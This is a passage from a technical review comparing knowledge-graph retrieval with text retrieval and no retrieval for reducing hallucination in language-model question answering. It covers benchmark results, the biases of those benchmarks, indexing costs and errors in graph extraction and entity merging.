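Graph facts raised GPT-4o's FActScore by about 20 points. Llama-3.1-8B gained as much, and with the graph it scored higher than GPT-4o did without one. Answers scored about three points higher with paths or subgraphs than with separate triples, which fits the idea that connected facts are more useful. Paths and subgraphs scored nearly the same.

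Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step didn't help. When it also produced several answers and chose the most consistent one, its factual accuracy, measured by FActScore, fell to 53.2%. Yet the model judge's "correctness" rating, which measures how clearly and specifically an answer addresses the question, rose from 60.4% to 66.6%.

Even with the graph, about a quarter of GPT-4o's claims failed FActScore. Many of these may be true, since only 9% to 10% of claims failed SAFE. With subgraphs, the share of unsupported claims fell by similar proportions on both checks, 45% on FActScore and 48% on SAFE.

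### How the test favours the graph

OKGQA's questions suit its graph because a language model generated them from DBpedia's entities and relations. Sui and colleagues say that DBpedia can answer them all, although their own check found complete relation paths for only 87%. People using a real system also ask about things its graph doesn't cover, so the average gain in use would probably be smaller.

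FActScore is also biased towards the graph, because FActScore and DBpedia both rely on Wikipedia and can share its errors. Graph facts also steer answers towards things Wikipedia mentions, whereas GPT-4o on its own may make more true claims that Wikipedia lacks. The score could therefore rise without the answers becoming more accurate.

The SAFE results make it unlikely that this explains the whole gain, because a web search can confirm claims that Wikipedia leaves out. But Google results include Wikipedia and sites that copy it, so SAFE isn't fully independent either. The researchers compared the quality ratings with human judgments on 100 questions. For FActScore and SAFE, they checked only that different judge models tended to agree, and those models could make the same mistakes.

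Some of the gain may come from the prompt, because the template for graph facts includes worked examples. The fairest baseline is therefore GPT-4o with four examples, and the gain over that baseline is 18 points.

Answer length could also matter, since shorter answers tend to score higher and OKGQA reports the share of supported claims rather than their number. *KARLA* (2026), which tested a different graph system, found that models made noticeably fewer claims when given one-hop graph facts. In OKGQA, however, the judge rated GPT-4o's answers as more comprehensive with subgraphs (76.6%) than without (65.4%), so they probably didn't lose much content. Together, these biases are more likely to have enlarged the gain than to have created it.

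### Separating retrieval failures from reading failures

OKGQA doesn't show why errors remained after retrieval. The facts may have been missing from the prompt, or the model may have misused them. KGQAGen-10k, a Wikidata question set from Zhang and colleagues, helps separate these causes because each question comes with a supporting subgraph, the smallest set of facts that justifies the answer. The researchers tested models alone, inside graph retrieval systems, and with the supporting subgraph in the prompt.

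| Model | Alone | With a graph retrieval system | With the correct subgraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B (2023) | 12.3% | 27.3% (RoG) | 73.8% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 54.2% | 59.9% (ToG), 60.2% (PoG) | 84.9% |

These figures are accuracy on 1,079 test questions, with GPT-4o-mini rechecking answers that failed exact match. PoG, the best retrieval system, added 6 points to GPT-4o's score, while supplying the correct facts added almost 31, so PoG achieved only about a fifth of the gain possible from better retrieval. RoG achieved about a quarter of the possible gain for Llama 2. GPT-4.1, a newer model, scored 57.0% without retrieval, so replacing GPT-4o with GPT-4.1 helped about half as much as adding PoG.

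The 15% missing from GPT-4o's score includes reading failures, but not all of these were false answers. With the correct subgraph, its first answer was right on 92.2% of questions. Some questions have several gold answers, and the lower accuracy figure suggests that GPT-4o often found one and missed others. A few failures may come from the small share of faulty questions in the set.

This comparison only approximately separates retrieval errors from reading errors. A supporting subgraph contains almost nothing irrelevant, whereas a real search returns both useful and distracting facts. If PoG retrieved the right triple among 50 others and GPT-4o overlooked it, the error would be counted as a retrieval failure. Abstentions also count as failures, so the scores can't show exactly how many false answers disappeared.

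### Medicine and other specialised fields

*A Knowledge Graph–Enhanced Question-Answering System for Chinese Patent Medicines in Pediatric Influenza* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, November 2026) counted unsupported statements directly. The researchers built a graph from 142 publications on treating childhood influenza with ready-made traditional Chinese remedies. The model DeepSeek-Flash extracted the facts, and people checked them. The same model then answered 80 questions with and without the graph, and three clinical experts judged the answers without knowing which ones used the graph.

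The experts found unsupported statements in 11 of 78 answers without the graph and in none of the 78 answers with it. They couldn't settle the other two pairs. Average accuracy rose from 2.02 to 3.05 out of 5, so many answers with the graph were still poor. A sample of this size can't establish that the true rate of unsupported statements is zero, because if about 4% of such answers contained one, a sample of 78 would still have none about one time in twenty.

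The graph system's prompt may account for part of the improvement, because it told the model to use only the retrieved facts and to say when they were insufficient. An answer that admits a gap contains no unsupported claim but scores low on accuracy, which would fit the results. The researchers didn't test the instructions and the graph separately.

The questions also favoured the graph because they came from the same publications as the graph. Twenty of the 80 were about the sources of the evidence, which a model without those publications would be unlikely to identify. The experts checked whether evidence supported each statement, but a remedy can have published support without being effective.

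*Benchmarking Large Language Models on Heterogeneous Cognitive and Biomedical Knowledge Graphs* (Sarabadani, Rahsepar Fard and Jeirani, 2026) compared five models on 150 questions about drugs, genes, brain regions and mental processes. To use the graph, each model had to write a database query, which software then ran. The table shows the percentage of exact matches without and with the graph.

| Model | Single-hop (50 questions) | Multi-hop (70) | Broader reasoning (30) |
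|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 92 → 95 | 80 → 88 | 78 → 85 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 88 → 90 | 68 → 72 | 65 → 70 |
| Llama 3 | 85 → 88 | 55 → 55 | 52 → 50 |
| Qwen | 83 → 86 | 54 → 54 | 50 → 48 |
| BioGPT | 78 → 80 | 40 → 45 | 38 → 42 |

GPT-5.1 had the highest scores without retrieval and still gained the most from the graph on multi-hop questions, where Llama 3 and Qwen gained nothing. This seems to be because GPT-5.1 wrote better queries, which returned the right results 91% of the time, compared with 72% for Llama 3 and 70% for Qwen. A weaker model may have more to gain from the graph because it has learned fewer facts, but it is also worse at searching it.

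These results are weak evidence about hallucination, though. The paper reports that hallucination fell with the graphs, but it gives rates only for answers without them, from 7% for GPT-5.1 to 30% for BioGPT. The samples are also small, and an eight-point gain on 70 questions is only five or six more right answers. Some of the scores couldn't come from a single run, since 95% on 50 questions would mean 47.5 right answers, but they may be averages over several runs.

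### Does the gain shrink as models improve?

A stronger model already knows more of the answers, so retrieval has fewer errors to correct. Let $k$ be the share of questions that the model gets right alone, $f$ the share of its failures that retrieval fixes, and $b$ the share of its right answers that retrieval spoils. The change in accuracy is

$$\text{gain} = (1-k)f - kb$$

Suppose retrieval fixes 40% of a model's failures and spoils 5% of its right answers. The same retrieval system would then raise accuracy by 17.5 percentage points for a model that gets half the questions right alone, but lower it by half a point for a model that gets 90% right.

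The KGQAGen-10k results fit this pattern. Supplying the correct subgraph reduced the total number of failures by about 70% for Llama 2 and 67% for GPT-4o. Llama 2 started with nearly twice as many failures, so it gained 61 points while GPT-4o gained 31.

In OKGQA, the gain was no smaller for stronger models. All five models improved by 19 to 23 points on FActScore when given paths or subgraphs, although their scores without retrieval ranged from 41% to 55%. The stronger models made fewer unsupported claims without retrieval, and adding the graph removed a larger share of them. Even GPT-4o had plenty of room to improve, but newer models may not on questions about famous people and events.

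Tests of text retrieval give some idea of how much graph facts might help newer models. *Assessing Language Models for Scientific Applications* (2026) tested models on 250 questions about fusion physics. Retrieved evidence raised the average score of Gemma 4, an open model from Google, from 34.7 to about 49. GPT-5.4 scored 63.2 without retrieval and about 64 with it. *NanoKnow* (2026), which tested small research models, also found that the relative benefit of a passage containing the answer was smaller for larger models.

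GPT-5.4's score was far from perfect, so the fusion result doesn't mean that the model had no room to improve. The search tools' evidence may have repeated facts it could already recall, or its errors may have come from poor reasoning, which extra facts don't fix. *ListQA* (2026) separated missing knowledge from poor reasoning on questions whose answers are lists, by giving models the Wikipedia page that contained the facts. For the strongest models, the extra difficulty of complex questions came largely from missing knowledge. Smaller models also had difficulty combining the facts on the page.

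Models still lack knowledge of rare facts. In *KARLA*, models of every size tested did poorly without retrieval on questions about little-known entities. Supplying the triples one hop from the entity worked well. Larger models also make such errors. *Beyond Questions* (2026) gives the example of the Donald L. Conner House, an obscure building with its own Wikipedia article. Without retrieval, Gemini 3.1 Pro recalled its architect, address and year of construction. Claude Opus 4.6 produced only five facts and left out all three. GPT-5.4 named the wrong architect and put the house in the wrong place. One building can't establish an error rate, but a correct triple for the architect or the location would have contradicted GPT-5.4's answer.

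Few studies directly compare the strongest late-2026 models with and without a graph. The closest evidence comes from *Knowledge Graphs as Files* (Bai, Wang and Zhang, 2026), which tested agents searching graphs of products, research papers and biomedical data. On 710 requests, GPT-6-Luna, the smaller of the two GPT-6 models used, ranked a correct entity first 75.2% of the time. Without the links between entities, but with the text about each one, it did so 44.2% of the time. The drop was largest, from 91.0% to 45.5%, for research papers, where a request might combine a topic with an author's university.

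This shows that a current model still benefits from a graph's relations when requests are designed to depend on them. The agents returned ranked lists of entities, and Bai and colleagues scored only whether the right ones appeared, so the result doesn't show that the relations reduced hallucination.

Graph retrieval should help most with recent and private facts. Even a large model can't have learned a price that changed after its training ended or a contract that never left a company's files, so $k$ is close to zero for questions about them. Few of the comparisons above isolate these facts, and someone considering a graph can learn more from a small trial. Running the strongest available model without retrieval on a sample of real questions shows how many false answers there are to remove. A large gain is plausible if most of them come from facts that the model lacks and the graph contains.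 If they come from faulty reasoning, a graph will probably add cost and change little.

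## Graph retrieval compared with text retrieval

When a graph system beats a model without retrieval, the gain may come from having any facts in the prompt. Text retrieval also supplies facts, usually at lower cost, so a graph is worth building only if it finds facts that a text search misses or presents them in a form the model uses better. Graph systems have a much smaller advantage over text retrieval than over no retrieval. In OKGQA, GPT-4o's FActScore was about 20 points higher with graph facts than with the question alone, but only 3 to 6 points higher than with Wikipedia passages.

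Most direct comparisons report accuracy and don't separate false answers from abstentions. Two give some idea of the split, and in both, the better graph systems got more questions right than text retrieval but also gave more answers where they should have abstained.

### Four designs

Han and colleagues sort graph systems into four designs, which put quite different things in the prompt:

- A triple system has a language model extract triples from the documents, then collects those near the question's entities. For the question about where Marie Curie's doctoral adviser was born, the prompt would hold the three triples that lead from Curie to Luxembourg. A variant adds the text that each triple came from.
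- A community system groups closely linked entities and has a language model write a report on each group. Microsoft's GraphRAG can search these in two ways. Local search returns entities that match the question, with their relations and the more detailed reports, while global search returns only high-level reports. A report on Paris physicists of the 1890s might mention Curie and Lippmann but leave out Bonnevoie.
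- A passage-finding system, such as HippoRAG2, uses the graph only as an index, and the model reads the original text.
- A hierarchical system, such as RAPTOR, groups similar passages and summarises each group, then groups and summarises the summaries. It has no named relations, so it isn't strictly a knowledge graph, but papers often include it in these comparisons.

HippoRAG2 first looks for extracted facts that resemble the question and has a language model discard the irrelevant ones. It then starts a personalised PageRank walk, the method OKGQA used to trim its graph, from the entities in the remaining facts. The graph also contains the passages, linked to the entities they mention, so a walk that starts at Curie can reach a page about Lippmann's birth. The system returns the passages that score highest.

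The designs also differ in which errors can reach the prompt. A language model writes the triples and summaries, so a mistake it makes while building the index becomes evidence. In a passage-finding system, the same mistake can retrieve the wrong page but can't alter its text.

### Results by task

Han and colleagues gave every system the same documents, split into passages of about 256 tokens. GPT-4o-mini built the graphs, and Llama-3.1-8B wrote the answers. A single passage can usually answer a question from Natural Questions, while questions from HotpotQA and MultiHop-RAG require several facts. F1 here measures how many words the answer shares with the reference answer.

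| Material in the prompt | Natural Questions (F1) | HotpotQA (F1) | MultiHop-RAG (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text passages | 64.8 | 60.0 | 67.0 |
| Triples | 34.3 | 25.0 | 41.2 |
| Triples and their source text | 50.3 | 42.6 | 48.5 |
| Community system, local search | 63.0 | 61.7 | 69.0 |
| Community system, global search | 54.5 | 45.2 | 64.4 |
| Passages found through a graph (HippoRAG2) | 61.0 | 63.0 | 70.3 |
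| Hierarchical summaries (RAPTOR) | 60.0 | 61.3 | 68.8 |

Text retrieval did best on the single-fact questions, but HippoRAG2 beat it by about three points on the other two sets. Retrieving only triples did badly on all three sets, partly because about a third of the answer entities were missing from the extracted graph.

Graph retrieval doesn't always improve answers to questions that require several facts. On the multi-hop questions in NovelQA, a set of questions about novels, text retrieval scored 47.3%, while two graph methods, HippoRAG2 and local search, scored 47.8% and 47.0%.

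The MultiHop-RAG results vary far more by question type than is apparent from the overall scores. The last column covers questions the documents can't answer, where the correct response is to say there isn't enough information.

| System | Inference | Comparison | Time | Unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text passages | 92.2 | 57.6 | 30.7 | 96.0 |
| Triples | 55.8 | 22.6 | 18.7 | 98.7 |
| Community, local | 86.9 | 60.6 | 50.6 | 80.1 |
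| Community, global | 89.3 | 64.0 | 53.3 | 19.3 |
| HippoRAG2 | 91.5 | 58.4 | 49.9 | 85.7 |
| RAPTOR | 91.9 | 55.3 | 45.3 | 90.0 |

HippoRAG2 and both community searches gained about 20 points on questions about time. Their scores fell on unanswerable questions, and global search got only 19% of those right. Most of its failures were presumably invented answers, and Han and colleagues interpret the result as a sign of increased hallucination risk. A high-level report nearly always contains something related to the question, which may make the model more likely to answer. The triple system scored highest on unanswerable questions, but its low scores elsewhere suggest that it often retrieved nothing useful.

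### Does the graph help, or just the extra material?

Local search put an average of 9,770 tokens in the prompt, compared with 3,631 for text retrieval. To see how much this difference mattered, Han and colleagues reran the comparison with the larger Llama-3.1-70B and retrieved more text passages until the prompts were similar in length.

| System | Inference | Comparison | Time | Unanswerable | Overall |
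|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text, usual length | 94.9 | 56.3 | 25.7 | 91.4 | 65.8 |
| Text, matched length | 96.0 | 59.6 | 43.7 | 88.7 | 71.0 |
| Community, local | 92.0 | 60.2 | 49.1 | 88.7 | 71.2 |

Nearly all of the graph's overall advantage disappeared. It still led by about five points on questions about time, while text retrieval led by four points on inference questions. Graph and text retrieval tied on unanswerable questions, so with this model the graph itself did not cause more invented answers at equal length. Adding passages made text retrieval slightly worse at recognising unanswerable questions too.

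A better graph raised overall accuracy but brought back the problem with unanswerable questions. When the graph was built by GPT-4o instead of GPT-4o-mini, the 70B model's overall accuracy rose from 71.2% to 75.1%, but its accuracy on unanswerable questions fell from 88.7% to 81.1%. Choosing the graph with the higher overall accuracy would therefore probably lead to more fabrication.

Graph and text systems also get different questions right. With the 8B model on MultiHop-RAG, 13.6% of all questions were answered correctly by local search but not text retrieval, and 11.6% by text retrieval but not local search. With the 70B model, putting the material from both systems in the prompt improved on the better single system by 6.4%. Having a model choose one system for each question gave a 1.1% improvement but took less computation.

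Community reports were designed for broad questions about a whole collection. Han and colleagues compared the systems on four summarisation sets, but most of the questions concern specific people or events, which doesn't favour global search. On two of the sets, they used GPT-5.4 to judge the summaries on comprehensiveness and diversity, but not on whether they were true. They averaged the results over both answer orders to reduce the judge's bias. Text retrieval won on comprehensiveness in more than 90% of comparisons, and global search won on diversity in 54% to 57%.

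### Novels and medical guidelines

Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2025) built the GraphRAG-Bench benchmark in *When to use Graphs in RAG* to find out when graphs help. Its material comes from old novels, whose plots are loosely organised, and medical guidelines, which are tightly structured. The four types of question range from looking up one fact to creative tasks such as retelling a scene as a newspaper article. GPT-4o-mini answered the questions. The table shows three of the nine systems tested. The text system includes a reranker, a second model that reorders the retrieved passages by relevance.

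| Question type | Text, novels | HippoRAG2, novels | Microsoft GraphRAG, novels | Text, medical | HippoRAG2, medical | Microsoft GraphRAG, medical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact lookup | 60.9 | 60.1 | 49.3 | 64.7 | 66.3 | 38.6 |
| Complex reasoning | 42.9 | 53.4 | 50.9 | 58.6 | 62.0 | 47.0 |
| Summary | 51.3 | 64.1 | 64.4 | 65.8 | 63.1 | 41.9 |
| Creative | 38.3 | 48.3 | 39.1 | 60.6 | 68.1 | 53.1 |

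The scores measure both factual agreement with a reference answer and similarity in meaning to it, so they aren't the share of correct answers. HippoRAG2 and text retrieval scored about the same on fact lookup. HippoRAG2 scored 10 to 13 points higher than text retrieval on the harder questions about novels, but only 3 points higher on medical reasoning and slightly lower on medical summaries. Microsoft's GraphRAG scored lower than text retrieval on every type of medical question.

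HippoRAG2 used about 1,000 tokens per question and basic text retrieval about 900, so prompt length can't explain HippoRAG2's gains here. The questions may have favored HippoRAG2, though, because Xiang and colleagues generated them from entities and relations extracted from the same texts, much as a graph system would.

Finding more evidence did not always improve the answers. On complex questions about novels, HippoRAG, the predecessor of HippoRAG2, retrieved 87.9% of the necessary evidence, compared with 64.5% for text retrieval. But its answers scored lower, at 38.5 compared with 42.9. HippoRAG's prompts were about eight times as long as those of basic text retrieval and contained much more irrelevant material, which may have made the evidence harder for the model to find.

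For the creative tasks, Xiang and colleagues also measured faithfulness, the share of relevant statements that the retrieved material supports. Of their scores, this is the closest to a measure of hallucination as unsupported claims. Text retrieval scored 49% on novels and 37% on medical guidelines. HippoRAG2 scored 50% and 59%, and LightRAG scored 57% and 79%. But LightRAG's prompts averaged about 100,000 tokens, and a prompt that long will contain support for many more statements. Microsoft's GraphRAG also used long prompts but scored only 33% on the medical guidelines.

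### Better retrieval with the same answers

Several of these comparisons change the retriever, the prompt and the amount of material at once. In *Lightfoot*, Allu (2026) controlled for this by giving each system's top ten passages to the same model, GPT-5.6-Luna, with the same prompt. The Lightfoot system retrieves passages, as HippoRAG2 does, but makes no language-model calls during retrieval. It starts its PageRank walk from entities named in the question and the two facts most similar to it, then combines the resulting ranking with a reranker's.

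Recall in the next table is the percentage of necessary passages that appear among the top five retrieved. MuSiQue and 2WikiMultiHopQA (2Wiki in the table) are sets of multi-hop questions.

| System | Recall, MuSiQue | Recall, 2Wiki | Recall, HotpotQA | Exact match, MuSiQue | Exact match, 2Wiki | Exact match, HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text with reranker | 56.7 | 73.0 | 94.2 | 33.3 | 48.7 | 64.0 |
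| HippoRAG2 | 61.3 | 90.3 | 93.0 | 36.3 | 55.0 | 63.0 |
| Lightfoot | 66.0 | 90.7 | 95.5 | 38.3 | 55.3 | 65.0 |

Lightfoot found more of the passages than HippoRAG2 on MuSiQue, but their exact-match scores differed by at most two points on all three sets, and none of the differences was statistically significant. A two-point gap means little because repeating the answering step alone changed whether 9 to 22 of the 300 answers were correct.

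Graph retrieval improved some answers compared with text retrieval. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, Lightfoot scored almost 18 points higher than text retrieval in recall, about 7 points higher in exact match and nearly 10 points higher in answer F1. The F1 difference was statistically significant. On HotpotQA, which papers often use to demonstrate the value of graphs, text retrieval with a reranker did about as well as Lightfoot.

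The prompt required the model always to give its best guess. Without abstentions, a rise in correct answers means a fall in incorrect ones, so the 2WikiMultiHopQA gain is modest evidence of less factual error. The result doesn't show how the systems would behave if they could decline to answer.

In an earlier version of the experiment, where each system used its own answering method, Lightfoot seemed to beat HippoRAG2 by 7.7 points of exact match on HotpotQA and to lose to it by 8.4 points of F1 on 2WikiMultiHopQA. Both gaps disappeared when the two systems used the same prompt. Some of the gaps in other published comparisons may also come from differences in answering method.

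A stronger text search also narrows the graph's lead. Lightfoot and the text system both use an embedding model, which turns text into numbers so software can compare meanings. With three larger embedding models, Lightfoot's recall advantage over text retrieval shrank from about 9 points to between 5 and 8 on MuSiQue, and from almost 18 to between 13 and 16 on 2WikiMultiHopQA. *Read the Route* (2026) found similar gaps between HippoRAG2 and a large text-embedding model, with 5 points on MuSiQue, 17 on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 1 on HotpotQA.

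### When the system can say "unknown"

*Reducing Hallucinations in Complex Question Answering using Simple Graph-based Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Wedge, Stutter and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4 on 510 hard questions from the MoNaCo benchmark, such as one asking for every battle of the first three Anglo-Dutch Wars and who won each. The model worked with no retrieval, with a text search tool, or with text search plus graph tools. When it had tools, it was told to answer "unknown" if it couldn't find the information. The study counted false answers and abstentions separately.

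The graph in this study links Wikipedia articles to their sections, their paragraphs and the other articles they mention. It contains no triples such as "Gabriel Lippmann, place of birth, Bonnevoie". The model can use tools to search article titles, list an article's headings, open a section or follow links.

The researchers ran each version three times, and a model from another company classified the answers. The table shows median counts, so some columns don't add up to 510.

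| Result | Text search | Text search and graph tools | No retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully correct | 59 | 145 | 174 |
| Correct but incomplete | 32 | 59 | 86 |
| Mix of true and false claims | 15 | 48 | 80 |
| Entirely wrong | 34 | 83 | 136 |
| Abstained | 362 | 175 | 34 |

With graph tools, the model answered 65% of the questions instead of 28%. Fully correct answers more than doubled, but answers containing a false claim rose from 49 to 131. The share of answers containing a false claim rose from 35% to 39%.

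A stricter count, which treats incomplete answers as wrong, gives similar results. Text search produced 58 right answers, 84 wrong ones and 363 abstentions. With graph tools added, there were 142 right answers, 191 wrong ones and 177 abstentions. With no retrieval, there were 174 right answers, 301 wrong ones and 35 abstentions.

In a study by Wedge and colleagues, the model gave more answers with a false claim when it used graph tools than when it used text search. It gave fewer than when it worked alone, with the count falling by about two fifths, from 216 to 131. Wedge and colleagues are referring to this second comparison when they write in their abstract that graph tools can halve the number of hallucinated answers.

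Which version is best depends again on $c$, the harm of a wrong answer relative to the good of a right one. If an incomplete answer counts as half a right one and a mixed answer as half a wrong one, the scores are:

- $75 - 41.5c$ for text search
- $174.5 - 107c$ for text search with graph tools
- $217 - 176c$ for no retrieval

With $c = 1$, the researchers' weighting, the version with graph tools scores highest. Text search outscores it once $c$ passes about 1.5, and above 1.8 a system that never answered would outscore all three. When wrong answers do little harm, with $c$ below about 0.6, the model scores highest without any retrieval. That last result depends on the questions being about Wikipedia, which GPT-5.4 was probably trained on, so it wouldn't carry over to private documents.

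The study doesn't show that the graph's links caused the improvement. Text search returned paragraphs by matching chunks of only 500 characters, while the graph tools could open whole sections and the fact boxes at the top of articles. The model rarely followed links between articles, and it never used the tool for finding the shortest path between two articles. A text system that could open the rest of a page might have done as well.

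The graph database company Neo4j funded the project, and the tools run on its software. The researchers state that the funding did not influence the study's design, analysis or interpretation. They did little manual checking of the judge's scores, and the judge's two scales sometimes contradicted each other. It rated 14 answers produced with graph tools fully correct on one scale and wrong on the other.

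### Which questions gain

A graph helps most when the question doesn't name the entity whose page holds the answer, as in the Curie question. Allu found that questions in MuSiQue name the main entity of the first necessary passage 83% of the time. This falls to 36% for the second passage and 28% for the third and fourth. Most of the passages for HotpotQA questions can be found from the question's wording, which explains why a graph adds so little there.

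The number of hops is therefore only a rough guide. It may also affect how easy a wrong answer is to spot. In *Anchored Confabulation*, Lathkar (2026) used text retrieval with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on MuSiQue and scored how confident each answer sounded. Wrong answers sounded confident 33% of the time on two-hop questions, 48% on three-hop questions and 30% on four-hop questions. Lathkar argues that the model can invent a plausible middle link in a three-hop chain but becomes more hesitant when the chain is longer. The drop at four hops is uncertain because there were only 76 four-hop questions.

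Lathkar also argues that finding part of a chain can be worse than finding none of it. The experiment added correct intermediate facts to the prompts for 160 three-hop questions and measured how well a confident tone predicted that a graph system would have given a better answer. A score of 0.5 means that tone predicts nothing, and higher scores mean that a graph system is more likely to improve on confident answers than on less confident ones. The score was 0.61 with no added facts, 0.66 with one, 0.60 with two and 0.54 with all three.

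The rise after one fact is weak evidence. The significance tests compared each value with 0.5, not with the value before it. When confidence was measured differently, the first fact lowered the result from 0.62 to 0.59. In a separate sample of 200 questions, the basic link between confidence and needing the graph was no longer significant. The fall once the prompt held all the facts is more consistent, which suggests that complete chains matter more than extra related facts.

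The paper also reports very large gains from graph retrieval, including a rise in F1 from 0.08 to 0.41 on MuSiQue. These gains are poor evidence that graph retrieval is better. The text system scored only 0.07 on Natural Questions, where Han and colleagues got 0.65 with a much smaller model, so either its retrieval or the scoring of its answers probably had a serious problem. The graph system's prompts also included text passages, so it had more material than the text system.

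### What a graph costs

Building an extracted graph takes much longer than preparing documents for text search. Han and colleagues needed a little over two minutes to prepare the MultiHop-RAG documents for text retrieval, about 93 minutes for the community system and 128 for the triple system. When searching, local search took less time than text retrieval, while the triple system took about eight times as long.

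In a test on LongBench-v2, a set of questions about long documents, HippoRAG2 used 221 million tokens in total and text retrieval used 33 million. The difference in price would be even larger, because nearly all of the text retrieval tokens went through an embedding model, which is cheaper to run than a language model. HippoRAG2 scored higher than text retrieval on questions about several documents (40.3% against 35.1%) but lower on questions about a single document (33.8% against 37.5%).

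The absolute cost can still be low. Allu priced the language-model calls needed to index 11,402 passages at $1.64 for Lightfoot, $2.23 for HippoRAG2, $4.89 for FastGraphRAG and about $9.50 for LightRAG. If costs grow in proportion to the number of passages, indexing a million would cost roughly $200 with HippoRAG2 and $830 with LightRAG. A graph of document structure, like the one Wedge and colleagues built, needs no language model to extract facts because software can read the headings and links directly.

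Some systems are also hard to keep up to date. When Allu deleted a tenth of the documents, Lightfoot took 14 seconds and HippoRAG2 took 9. LightRAG had to rewrite its descriptions of the affected entities, which took 3.7 hours and 2,187 language-model calls. FastGraphRAG had no way to delete documents, so removing outdated facts would mean rebuilding the index.

### Choosing by type of question

The table shows which method is probably better for each type of question. Most of the evidence is about accuracy. Where the two methods were close, a different model or a better text search could change the result.

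| Type of question | Likelier choice | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| One detailed fact | Text | Text led narrowly on Natural Questions (Han and colleagues) and was about level with HippoRAG2 on fact lookup (Xiang and colleagues). |
| Several facts, with the entities named in the question | Text with a reranker | It nearly matched the graph systems on HotpotQA (Allu). |
| A chain through entities the question doesn't name | A graph that finds passages | Recall rose by 9 to 18 points on two sets, with smaller gains in correct answers (Allu). |
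| Comparisons and questions about time | A graph, by a small margin | At equal prompt length, it led by about 5 points on time and less than 1 on comparisons (Han and colleagues). |
| Broad summaries | Text for completeness, community reports for variety | A GPT-5.4 judge preferred each on that criterion, without checking truth (Han and colleagues). |
| Complex questions where some wrong answers are acceptable | Text search with tools for navigating documents | Correct answers more than doubled, but so did answers with false claims (Wedge and colleagues). |
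| Questions the documents may not answer | Text, and not global search | Text handled 96% correctly and global search 19% with a small model (Han and colleagues). |

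## Errors in building the graph and matching questions to it

A graph system can go wrong before the language model reads any facts. The graph may misstate the documents it came from, or the software may look up the wrong entity or relation. The system usually still returns facts, and sometimes a correct answer, so these errors are easy to miss.

### What extraction leaves out

Suppose a hospital's guidelines say, "Until 2021, doctors believed the drug might help adults who did not have kidney disease." A language model could extract the triple "drug, helps, adults" from this sentence, which leaves out the date, the uncertainty and the exclusion of people with kidney disease. A system that retrieved this triple could tell a patient with kidney disease that the drug helps, and the retrieved evidence would support that answer.

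Extraction software can also reverse a statement by dropping a "not". *LinearRAG* (2025) gives the example "Einstein did not win the Nobel Prize for his theory of relativity", which may become a triple in which he did. Other triples are useless rather than false. *TripleGrader* (2026) notes that some contain pronouns in place of names, so a search for Gabriel Lippmann would not find "he, place of birth, Bonnevoie".

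A triple has only three slots, so a date or condition must be stored outside the triple or written into an entity's name. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Effective Knowledge Graph Constructors?*, allowed long entity names when they built graphs from research papers on children's mental well-being. One name described a link between babies' television viewing at 12 months and their cognitive skills at four and a half years. This keeps the ages, but such long names rarely match each other, so the triples don't connect. The largest connected part of GPT-5.4's first graph held only 0.4% of the entities.

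The researchers then had each model split compound names and link specific entities to general concepts. The largest connected part of the graph grew from 16% to 73% of the entities for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but only to 2% for GPT-5.4. A search that has to follow several links would reach far more of Gemini's graph. More links aren't always better, though, since some may join things that don't belong together.

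### How accurate extraction is

The usual measures are precision and recall. *From "Strings" to "Things" for Personal Knowledge Graphs* (2026) calculates both by comparing extracted triples with a reference list. Recall here is the share of the list that the software extracted. It is hard to measure on ordinary documents because people can reasonably turn the same paragraph into different triples.

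*A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026) gives a figure for precision. Of 6,014 triples that a research system extracted, 2.4% were faulty:

- 1.48% gave a relation that the evidence suggested but did not state.
- 0.65% had no basis in the evidence.
- 0.27% distorted the direction or meaning. One said that media misrepresentation of LGBTQ+ people worsens legal barriers for transgender people, which reversed cause and effect.

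Even with a precision of 97.6%, errors add up over several hops. If errors were independent, about 7% of three-triple paths would contain at least one faulty triple, since $0.976^3 \approx 0.93$.

Chen and colleagues assessed the accuracy and completeness of each model's triples in a version of their paper updated with 2026 models. They had no reference list, so they used GPT-4.1 to rate the triples from 0 to 5. GPT-5.4 scored 4.83 for accuracy and 4.95 for completeness, compared with 4.41 and 4.62 for GPT-4o. Llama 4 Maverick scored lowest, at 3.98 and 4.28, partly because some of its output was too malformed to read. On a sample of 249 triples, GPT-4.1's ratings exactly matched those of human experts 81% of the time.

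These ratings suggest that newer models omit less and make fewer mistakes, but they can't be converted into an error rate, because a score of 4.83 could reflect many triples with trivial flaws or a few with serious ones. Weaker models can omit much more. In the comparison by Han and colleagues, about a third of the answer entities were missing from the graphs GPT-4o-mini built.

Relations seem harder to extract than entities. *KGCQual* (2026) found worse scores for relations than for noun phrases in every system it tested. Checking only that the right names are in the graph would therefore miss many errors.

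### Merged and split entities

Software that builds a graph has to determine which names refer to the same entity. If it merges two entities that share a name, it mixes their facts. Suppose it stores both Marie Curie and her daughter Irène as "Curie". Irène's doctoral adviser was her mother, so the graph would list Curie as her own adviser. A search for the country where Curie's adviser was born could then return both Luxembourg and Poland.

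The opposite error splits one entity into several. If the graph stores "Marie Curie" and her birth name, "Maria Skłodowska", as different people, the link to Lippmann may be attached to only one of them. A search that starts from the other would not find him.

*Inside CORE-KG* (Meher and Domeniconi, 2025) measured duplicate entries for the same entity in graphs that Llama 3.3 70B extracted from 20 US court cases about human smuggling. Microsoft's GraphRAG merges entities only if their names and types match exactly, so one graph had separate entries for "Interstate Highway 35", "Interstate" and "I-35". The researchers tried having the model replace different names for the same thing with a single name before extraction. They also tried stricter extraction instructions, which defined each entity type and excluded courts and other legal boilerplate.

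| Method | Duplicate entities | Irrelevant entities |
|---|---|---|
| Default GraphRAG | 30.5% | 27.4% |
| Stricter instructions | 26.0% | 17.4% |
| Consistent names | 21.2% | 28.9% |
| Both | 20.3% | 16.7% |

Most of the reduction in duplicates from the two remedies came from making names consistent, but a fifth of the entities were still duplicates. The stricter instructions also removed some useful details, such as the bushes that hid border agents beside the road. Meher and Domeniconi didn't test how either change affected answers.

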